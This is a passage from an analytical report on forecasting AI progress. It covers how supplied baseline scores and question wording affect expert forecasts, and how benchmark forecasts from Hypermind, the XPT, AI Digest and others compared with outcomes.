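The weight w is 0 if the baseline has no pull and 1 if the forecaster just repeats it. Subtracting the outcome from both sides gives the error:

forecast error = w × (baseline − outcome) + (1 − w) × (own estimate − outcome)

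Suppose a forecaster's own estimate for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 would have been 35%. The baseline was 19%, and the best score turned out to be 40.7%. Now suppose the same person forecasts a slow-moving quantity, such as the share of a country's electricity that comes from wind. The baseline is again 19% and their own estimate is 35%, but the outcome is 22%.

| Weight on the baseline (w) | Forecast | Wind share: points too high | FrontierMath: points too low |
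|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 13 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 31% | 9 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 5 | 13.7 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 1 | 17.7 |

The same habit nearly eliminates the error on wind and triples it on FrontierMath. In general, some pull toward the baseline helps when the outcome lies between the baseline and the forecaster's own estimate, because it corrects an exaggerated forecast of change. Any pull makes the forecast worse when the outcome is farther from the baseline than that estimate.

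Real forecasters have made both kinds of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the XPT's 169 participants on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The participants underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. A somewhat stronger pull toward the starting values would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI ones worse. People tend to underestimate exponential growth even without an anchor, so underestimation is probably the more common error for quantities that double every year.

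If the baseline's errors and the forecaster's own errors both average zero and are unrelated, the best weight on the baseline is the square of the forecaster's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. If the wind share typically moves by 3 points over a year and the forecaster is typically off by 9, the best weight is 81 / (81 + 9) = 0.9. For a benchmark that typically moves by 20 points, with a forecaster who is typically off by 10, it is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. Even 0.2 is too high, because the best score on a benchmark cannot fall, so the baseline is too low nearly every time and its errors do not average zero.

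The defence is right that a current score is evidence, but the score becomes less informative as the forecast date gets further away. The 19% deserved less weight for LEAP's 2028 date than for 2026, and hardly any for 2031. Forecasters would have to make these adjustments themselves, and the experiments give little reason to think they do it well, since participants gave considerable weight to a number from a wheel of fortune, which deserved none.

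A second problem with calling the pull rational is that learning the current score should often move a forecast away from it. The hypothetical forecaster who answered 35% because they thought the top score was only 10% should go up to 44% on learning that it is 19%, unless the figure also changes how fast they expect scores to rise. If they go down to 30%, that looks like anchoring. This test doesn't work for people who had overestimated the current score. Someone who believed it was 30% and expected a gain of 10 points should drop from 40% to 29%, toward the baseline. But when scores are rising, people with old information mostly underestimate the current score, so using the baseline sensibly would move their forecasts away from it.

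An organiser could measure the pull by rearranging the model to give w = (own estimate − forecast) / (own estimate − baseline). In the hypothetical split-sample test earlier, the median was 45% without the baseline and 32% with it, so w = (45 − 32) / (45 − 19) = 0.5. That figure is only the net effect, because any upward corrections from people who had underestimated the present would hide some of the pull. LEAP's real data don't allow even this net estimate, because its median forecast of 31% fits more than one explanation. Experts might have said 35% without the baseline and put a quarter of the weight on it, or they might have expected 31% all along.

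### What might reduce the pull

LEAP offers prizes for accuracy, but these may not stop a supplied number from pulling forecasts toward it. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the wheel-of-fortune effect.

If organisers instead tried to select forecasters who resist anchors, the results would mostly come down to chance with existing measures of susceptibility. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that these measures are not dependable.

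A more promising idea is to ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate. In studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but it fell outside them in about 30% of cases. They blamed this partly on anchoring, because people start from a best estimate and don't move far enough up or down from it. Naming the extremes first takes away that starting point. It should also help if selective accessibility is the better explanation, because a forecaster who has to name a highest plausible FrontierMath score must think about how models could get there.

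The evidence for this order of questions is indirect, though, because Tversky and Kahneman compared two kinds of question and never varied the order. For 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named a value so high or so low that they saw only a 10% chance of the truth lying beyond it. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave odds on which side of each the truth lay. If the kind of question made no difference, the second group should have answered 9 to 1. Their median was 3 to 1, closer to even odds, as expected if they had started from 50-50 or from the value in the question.

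The first group was overconfident, since events it considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. Switching formats therefore replaces overconfidence with excess caution, or the reverse. Asking both ways and averaging might do better, since the midpoint of 10% and 34% is 22%, close to both observed rates, but that is a guess from a single experiment on general knowledge.

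LEAP's quantile questions are of the first kind, and there are reasons to keep them. They don't give forecasters a threshold to start from, and *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* found in simulations that they measure a forecaster's skill with fewer questions than the probability format does. But a baseline printed above a quantile question still gives forecasters a number to start from, and asking for extremes first won't remove it. For FrontierMath, the lowest plausible value is roughly the baseline itself, so asking for extremes first can only help at the top of the range. The highest value a forecaster names may then become an anchor itself and raise the best estimate. That would have made forecasts more accurate in 2025, but it would make them less accurate in a year when progress stalled.

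*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) suggests eliciting very small probabilities by giving people a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and asking whether their own estimate is higher or lower. This addresses a real problem, since people often treat tiny probabilities as zero and tend to exaggerate them once asked to think about them. But the wheel-of-fortune experiment also began by asking people whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number. Whether the method helps depends on the comparison value, and nobody knows how to choose one for an unprecedented event.

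The institute has started to test such methods on questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in a study led by Pavel Atanasov, some ways of asking about low probabilities produced more accurate answers than others. The study had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up.

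## The view that wording and format matter more than the briefing

On this view, the wording of a question affects forecasts more than a baseline such as "19%" printed underneath it. In surveys of AI researchers, wording alone has moved the typical answer by decades. Organisers also have to word the question before they decide what to print underneath, yet people who argue about baselines take the question itself for granted.

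The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and randomly gave them different versions of some questions. These split-sample tests compare wordings but don't measure the effect of a briefing, so they can show that wording matters a great deal but not that it matters more than the briefing.

### One curve, two formats

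Someone who forecasts when an event will happen has in mind, at least in principle, a probability that it will happen by each future year, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. These probabilities form a rising curve called a cumulative distribution function.

A forecaster with this curve would answer "50%" to a fixed-year question about 2045, and "2045" to a fixed-probability question about 50%.

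*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. It describes the question formats as logically equivalent, except that they pick out different points on the same curve. Yet the format changed the answers to every forecasting question in the survey, and it had also changed answers in pilot studies.

Each respondent gives only three points, so analysts have to fill in the rest of the curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes fitting a smooth curve to each person's points and then combining everyone's curves into one. Both steps involve judgement calls. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, and averages the curves. The year its reports give for a 50% chance is the year in which the averaged curve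 crosses 50%, which may not match any respondent's own answer.

### A gap of about half

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in a separate survey of 296 researchers, most of whom answered in 2019. Respondents estimated when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Those randomly assigned the fixed-probability format gave timelines 57% shorter than those assigned the fixed-year format. When the analysis included both personal characteristics and features of the survey, only the format significantly predicted the answers.

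The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents with the fixed-probability format put the 50% point 17 years away, and those with the fixed-year format put it 34 years away. Each respondent saw only one format, so nobody could notice the inconsistency.

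A gap in years can be hard to interpret, so the table converts it into probabilities. For simplicity, the calculation gives the event the same chance of happening each year until it happens.

| 50% point | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years away | 33% | 56% | 87% |
| 34 years away | 18% | 33% | 64% |

The choice of format is enough to turn an event that probably won't happen within 20 years into one that probably will.

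The 17-year gap between formats is also larger than the much-noticed 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined 50% year for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Comparing those two surveys is still fair, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years and gave them equal weight. Even the fixed-year group's 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the combined 37 years in 2022. A survey that keeps its wording constant can therefore track changes in opinion quite well while leaving the level of opinion very uncertain. But comparing a fixed-year survey from one organisation with a fixed-probability survey from another could show a 17-year shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

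The 2024 results would show whether the gap persists. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that they were coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Grace lists inconsistency across wordings first among the survey's weaknesses.

### Why the formats might disagree

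One possible reason is that fixed-probability questions don't allow the answer "never". Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that an event will never happen can answer any fixed-year question with a probability of 70% or less. But they can't honestly name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, and if they name one anyway, their curve rises too early.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, raise this problem about their own survey, which asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public when an AI system would have subjective experience. The median researcher gave a 70% chance by 2100 in the fixed-year format, but in the fixed-probability format named 2100 as the year the chance would reach 90%. In a separate question, the researchers gave an average chance of 29% that it would never happen, which is roughly the remaining 30% in the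 median fixed-year answer.

That survey is also the main counterexample to the usual pattern. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and compared the midpoints, they found no significant difference between the formats. The formats disagreed at the far end of the curve, which a comparison of midpoints would miss. The answers also varied enormously, perhaps because few people have a settled view about subjective experience, and that variation may have made a real difference hard to detect.

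Another possible reason is that the question contains numbers. AI Impacts usually asks about 10, 20 and 50 years, and a respondent may take those dates as a hint about the plausible range. If so, the dates act as an anchor even though the survey supplies no baseline. Nobody has tested this on AI researchers by changing the dates, though it would be easy to do. If the 50% point moved later when the survey asked about 20, 40 and 100 years, the dates would be part of the cause.

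Tversky and Kahneman's two-format experiment only partly supports this view. People who named values were overconfident, and people who gave odds were too cautious. The equivalent here would be fixed-year answers that are too close to 50%, which would flatten the curve by raising the early probabilities and lowering the late ones. That wouldn't necessarily move the midpoint, which is what shifted by 17 years.

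### What would show which format is better

No one has shown that either format is more accurate. Both Grace papers say so, and AI Impacts combines the two because it has no reason to prefer one. Averaging is a reasonable hedge, but if one format is right and the other is off by 17 years, the average will still be wrong, though by less than 17 years.

Recent events do not settle which format is better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that AI experts had expected progress to be slower than it was, which seems to favour the fixed-probability format because its dates are earlier. But fast progress makes any format that gives early dates look more accurate, just as it does a briefing that raises forecasts.

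A proper test would take the milestones that AI Impacts has asked about since 2016, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling book, and compare the two randomly assigned groups' forecasts with what happened. It would have to count the milestones that were not reached. Suppose there are 32 milestones, and the fixed-probability group's answers imply a 60% chance of reaching each within ten years, while the fixed-year group's answers give 40%. If 12 of the 32 (37.5%) were reached by then, the fixed-year group's forecasts would be closer.

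| Milestones in the test | Brier score for 60% | Brier score for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 12 that happened | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| All 32 | 0.285 | 0.235 |

Lower scores are better, so the conclusion reverses. Anyone who scores only the milestones AI has already reached will find that the format with earlier dates is better, regardless of which format is more accurate.

Two difficulties would remain. AI Impacts defined a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to, so when no lab has tried, somebody has to judge whether one could have. The groups also gave different kinds of answer. A fixed-year respondent states the ten-year probability directly, but the analyst has to estimate a fixed-probability respondent's from a fitted curve, so a poor fit would count against that format. Scoring both groups on probabilities for set dates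 and on dates for set probabilities would show whether the result depended on which group's answers were converted.

Even then, 32 milestones from one decade provide much less evidence than 32 independent tests would, because the same advances in AI drive most of them. Shorter forecasting horizons would help. A panel like LEAP could randomise the format of questions that resolve within a year or two, and repeat this over several years, including some in which progress is slower than expected.

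### Every task or every occupation

A much larger gap appears when the format stays the same and the words change. AI Impacts gave most respondents the question about every task, and a smaller random group one about "full automation of labor". Labour is fully automated, in this sense, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%:

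| Survey | Machines can do every task | All occupations are automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In the 2016 survey, respondents put a 50% chance of full automation 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues called the questions "logically similar". An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation as well. If anything, occupations should come first, since many tasks aren't part of any occupation. But each time the survey was run, the forecast for occupations was about seven decades or more later than the one for tasks.

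Both answers could make sense on some readings of the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so someone who fears a major war or a collapse in research should give a later date when that assumption is missing. But the fear would have to be severe to explain the gap. If machines have a 50% chance of doing every task within 24 years and the yearly chance is constant, the chance rises to about 93% by 2116. To bring that down to 50%, respondents would need to see about a 46% chance of a disruption that keeps AI from doing every task through 2116.

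Respondents may also have thought of "tasks" as mental work and "occupations" as including physical work. This can't explain much of the gap by itself, because the same researchers expected that in about 17 years AI would be able to wire a new home. The longest forecast for any of the 39 specific tasks was 27 years, for solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. To put full automation 93 years away, they would have to think that some jobs include a task far harder than any of these.

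Respondents may instead have read the question about occupations as asking when machines would actually replace workers, which could take decades longer than building the machines. The question explicitly told them to consider feasibility, not adoption, but this misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of such forecasts, describes the full automation estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". A researcher with 15 minutes for the entire survey could read the question the same way.

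Another explanation would leave the answers inconsistent but might mean that one is better than the other. Before the question about full automation, respondents gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Most of the common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, science, health care and management. On this explanation, respondents gave a late date because they had just pictured the hardest case. People who read "every task" may have pictured typical tasks, which would make their date too early for the question as worded.

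Grace and colleagues list most of these possibilities for the 2023 survey and say they do not know which is right. A split-sample test could distinguish them by changing one feature at a time. One group would get the question about occupations with the sentence on disruption added, another would get it without the preceding list of jobs, and a third would get it with a reminder that only feasibility counts. If one of those changes closed most of the gap, organisers would know how respondents had understood the original question.

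Until someone runs that test, the two dates are hard to use. A government that plans for machines to match people at everything by 2047 will act very differently from one that plans for 2116, and both could cite the same survey.

### When wording makes little difference

Not every wording change has such an effect. In 2023, AI Impacts gave some respondents an extra example of AI safety research before asking how much society should prioritise it, and the answers did not change noticeably.

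It also asked three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% when the question was about future AI advances in general, 5% when it was limited to the next 100 years, and 10% when it was about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. AI Impacts takes the similar medians as a sign that the finding is robust.

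This seems fair for the practical conclusion that a typical AI researcher sees a real risk. But the 10% for extinction through loss of control should be no higher than the 5% for extinction from AI by any route, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The averages were also in the wrong order, at 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for any route, and with samples of 661 and 1,321 people a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 survey had shown the same pattern. Respondents probably find a specific route to disaster easier to imagine than disaster in general.

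The FAQ also covers the worry that respondents who write 5% mean a tiny chance, as the public's answers to the "1 in X" question might suggest. Grace argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had not. Careless rounding is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a list of rare events might still have lowered the experts' answers too.

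The size of the effect may depend on the kind of answer people have to give. A number of years can be 5 or 500, and few respondents have a firm idea of when machines will do everything. The 17-year gap, like the "1 in X" result, is therefore a poor guide to how much the wording would change a forecast of next year's best FrontierMath score. Surveys can supply a baseline only for questions like the FrontierMath one.

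### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's most disputed question uses the organisers' own scale and an unusual way of asking. The first survey described three versions of the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The institute told respondents to consider what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a record label's, and it can book a family holiday. Some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. On average, experts gave the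 slow scenario 28% and the rapid scenario 23%, which leaves about half for the moderate scenario.

In a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. Respondents could not choose "none of these", and calling the scenario "slow" implies that they should expect at least this much progress. Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots thought household humanoids were about a decade away.

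One of LEAP's authors, writing in a personal capacity, replied that respondents had to pick the scenario that best matched the world, so those who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it. The instructions also acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree with the labels. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author added that other LEAP questions cover more extreme outcomes, that a longer list of scenarios would tire respondents, and that the panel is running its own tests of wording.

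The reply is right that the three options cover every possible future under a "best match" rule, but it doesn't address Bouchard's main concern, which was psychological. Respondents who were unsure may have assumed that the middle scenario was the organisers' idea of a normal outcome, and about half of the total went to it. Bouchard's own estimate, that the slow scenario had less than a 0.1% chance of coming true by the end of 2030, looks much too low after the progress that Todd describes. But a scale can influence its readers whether or not its critics are good at forecasting AI.

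The answers alone can't show whether the scale influenced them, because every respondent saw the same three scenarios. If AI Impacts had asked only about tasks, its replies would not have revealed that asking about occupations gives a date seven decades later. LEAP could test for a similar effect by giving a random half of its panel a fourth scenario, in which AI in 2030 is hardly better than in 2025. If the scale doesn't affect the answers, the new scenario should draw only from "slow", and the two together should still get about 28%. If they get more, part of the original answer came from the scale.

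### Predicting the panel instead of the event

The blogger titotal developed a separate criticism, which Bouchard had also raised. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the question asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match.

That is a forecast of a vote share, which is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who is barely confident that 30% of panellists will choose "slow" and one who is almost certain of it would both answer 30%.

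Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. They expect 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens, and 20% to call progress rapid even if it is not. The share they should expect is:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.36

So someone who believes 23% could sensibly answer 36%. That is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as titotal says it does for this question, because squared error rewards people for stating the average they expect. If the score were the plain distance from the result, the best answer would be 20%, which is 16 points lower, because a vote of 20% is by far the more likely of the two outcomes.

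The same arithmetic in reverse shows how little the reported 23% reveals. Take away the share of panellists who would say "rapid" in any case, then divide by the difference between the two shares:

| Panel says "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel says "rapid" if it is not | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Only in the top row, where the panel never makes a mistake or disagrees, does the answer equal the expert's own probability.

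In practice, probably few respondents did any of this. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. A footnote in the institute's own report had described the question in yet another way, as asking for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. Some respondents may well have given their own probability and others the expected vote, and nobody can tell which answers are which.

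The institute asked the question this way because whether progress counts as rapid is a matter of opinion, but a vote in 2030 will produce a number, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. Ezra Karger also argued that a stubborn panellist, who will say "rapid" whatever happens, can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. titotal replied that a single number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel.

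In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 56% of those asked said they disagreed at least moderately with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. Dreksler and colleagues had respondents guess the forecasts of other respondents, and the guesses were generally earlier than the actual forecasts. Respondents did guess their own group's forecasts accurately when the format was fixed-probability, so the format affects predictions of a panel's answers as well as predictions about AI.

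The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report. According to the revised sentence, quoted in a comment under its announcement *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the point did not greatly affect the report's results, since several pieces of evidence support each main finding. titotal agreed that the error affected one question out of 18 and did not invalidate the rest. The corrected sentence is accurate but less useful, because most readers want to know how likely rapid progress is, not how a panel will vote.

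titotal suggested splitting the question up. Experts would first give their own probability for each scenario, then the chance that each would get the most votes, and then the share of the panel they would expect to agree with them. The vote in 2030 could settle who was right about the winner. Nothing could settle the experts' own probabilities in the same way, which is why the institute had avoided asking for them.

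## Have forecasters who were shown the current score predicted well?

Showing forecasters the current score on a benchmark has usually not been enough for them to predict the next one well. Most of the AI forecasts that have resolved were too low, and the shortfall ranged from almost nothing to more than four fifths of the actual gain. Several of the supplied scores were already out of date, so forecasters also knew less about the present than the surveys intended.

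### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's research group had created. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two tested how well models recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them.

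*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that contestants predicted a best MATH score of 12.7% for June 2022, up from 6.9% when they made their forecasts. The actual score was 50.3%. They also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, where the result was about 68%. Their forecasts had given scores this high a very low probability. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, and recognition of altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

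The 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. Had the question resolved a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right and the contestants' 12.7% would have been too high. Knowing the current score didn't help them foresee a jump of more than 40 points.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter, which might explain some of the misses. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit explained his miss on MMLU, but was fairly sure it didn't explain his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score with software that didn't have this limit. The group gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3%, which models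 reached in 2022.

Some forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022, when the MATH record was 50%, Steinhardt published a forecast for June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the result was 69.6%, close to the middle of that forecast. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better overall. Hypermind's contestants did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running.

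That MMLU forecast shows how little people can learn from a current record. Steinhardt had warned publicly that Hypermind's median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two already published approaches should give about 74.2%. One contest participant skipped the MMLU question after learning the result for GPT-4 many months before the public did. The best published score was therefore well below what existing methods could achieve, and for part of the year it was also below what an existing model had achieved.

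The same participant recalled that Hypermind plotted the current values, and guessed that this "generally nice feature" had anchored ignorant forecasters downward. The first MATH forecast fits that explanation, since 12.7% is much closer to the then-current score of 6.9% than to the eventual 50.3%. But a forecaster who wasn't anchored could also have seen a score of 7% and expected it to double within a year. The contest had no group that forecast without seeing the plot, so we can't tell whether anchoring lowered the forecast.

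### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the outcomes but doesn't list the current scores participants saw. The record on MATH rose from 7% to 50% around the time participants were submitting their initial forecasts, so no single current score would have stayed correct.

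Many superforecasters missed this news at first. In the initial stage, their group forecast gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would exceed 55%, a gain of just five points in two years over what a model had already scored. The AI experts did not make this mistake, and Steinhardt suggests they may simply have heard about the new result in time. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts. One participant cited the 2021 contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

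Even so, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. They gave a 9.3% probability to the score that models achieved on MATH, 7.2% to the score on MMLU and 20.1% to the score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. Domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for high school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

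A baseline can't help much on questions like the Olympiad one, because the current value stays at "no AI has won gold" until the day one does.

The institute also compared the participants with simple rules on all 38 resolved questions. Individual forecasters did not beat the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

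This result may not mean that people who know the current value should just repeat it, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI benchmarks but about other subjects, such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The simple rules did well partly because many of the events were unlikely and did not happen, while other quantities moved slowly. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

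### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Besides the questions on revenue and risk ratings, it asked respondents to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and gave a current score for each. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model with much higher scores on some of these benchmarks, and the organisers later updated the scores shown.

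The median forecasts were good overall. Respondents expected a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks where 1 is the level of human experts, and the result was 1.13. The median forecast was within a point on FrontierMath, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

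Epoch AI looks for the causes in the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the past trend and stressed how hard the tasks were. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest that their models could carry out real attacks. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were working hard to improve on this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Their median forecast of 88% was slightly above the 87% of problems that at least one model had solved in Epoch AI's own tests.

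The supplied scores may explain as much as this reasoning does. Respondents were told that the best Cybench score was 35%. The organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). On SWE-bench Verified, many respondents started from a score that was too high, the 71.7% announced for o3. That score allowed o3 five attempts at each problem, but the survey counted only first attempts, and the best score on that basis in December 2024 was 62%.

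The error formula from the beginning of the report splits the two misses like this, for a respondent who started from 35% on Cybench and from 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified:

| | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score respondents used | 35% | 71.7% |
| Best score that counted | 45% | 62% |
| Median forecast | 62% | 88% |
| Outcome | 82% | 80.9% |
| Error from the wrong starting score | 10 points too low | 9.7 points too high |
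| Error in the expected gain | 10 points too low | 2.6 points too low |

The two forecasts missed in opposite directions partly because their baselines were also wrong in opposite directions. Measured from the scores that counted, respondents underestimated the gain on both benchmarks. The SWE-bench column is approximate because some respondents were still using the original figure of 55%, which would make their expected gain larger.

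### Before and after o3

The survey's apparent greatest success, a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath against an outcome of 40.7%, depended on how many people happened to answer before and after o3. People who answered before o3 saw a best score of 2%, and their median was about 30 points too low. People who answered afterwards knew that o3 had scored about 24%, and their median was about 10 points too high.

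The late group still did much better than the early one, which is good evidence for keeping baselines up to date. It might have done even better with a more suitable baseline. The 24% it was shown came from OpenAI's own tests, but the survey used Epoch AI's tests to settle the answer, and o3's best result on those was about 18.7%. If the group had started 5 points lower and expected the same gain, its overestimate would have been about half as large.

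People who forecast after o3 were also more likely to rank near the top. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people forecast before o3 and 275 afterwards. One of the project's staff came 41st overall and 8th among the early forecasters, so the top 41 must have included 8 early forecasters (6% of that group) and 33 late ones (12%).

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a baseline, though, because the o3 announcement both told people the new score and showed them how suddenly scores could rise. The two groups also chose when to answer, and people who wait for news may differ from people who don't.

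Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, so respondents as a group judged their uncertainty well. On company revenue, where the baseline was stale and growth was unusually fast, the ranges contained the outcome 58% of the time. Only 111 to 149 people gave usable ranges for each question, and because the ranges were optional, those who chose to give them may be more careful than the rest.

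The sample was also unusual. The organisers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They may have forecast well in 2025 because they expected fast progress anyway, and the same optimism could have made their forecasts too high in a slower year. It already led them to overestimate public concern. Respondents saw that about 0.4% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and predicted 2% by the end of the year. The outcome was 0.625%, so repeating the baseline would have been much more accurate.

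### Forecasts for 2026

The organisers ran a second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026. Its questions were about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. They cover the whole of 2026, so there are no final results yet.

One forecast from the same month already looks inaccurate, even though its author knew both the current score and the trend. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted how AI would do in tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without help. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026 the longest horizon at a 50% success rate was about five hours. The past trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24 in case progress had sped up.

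About a month later, METR estimated a time horizon of roughly 12 hours for a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That was already about 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings needed to go from 5 hours to 24. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra changed her mind partly because of other evidence, such as agents completing well-specified software projects that would take people weeks. Still, even a recent baseline gives forecasters little information about current capabilities when its uncertainty range is that wide.

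### Who is on the LEAP panel

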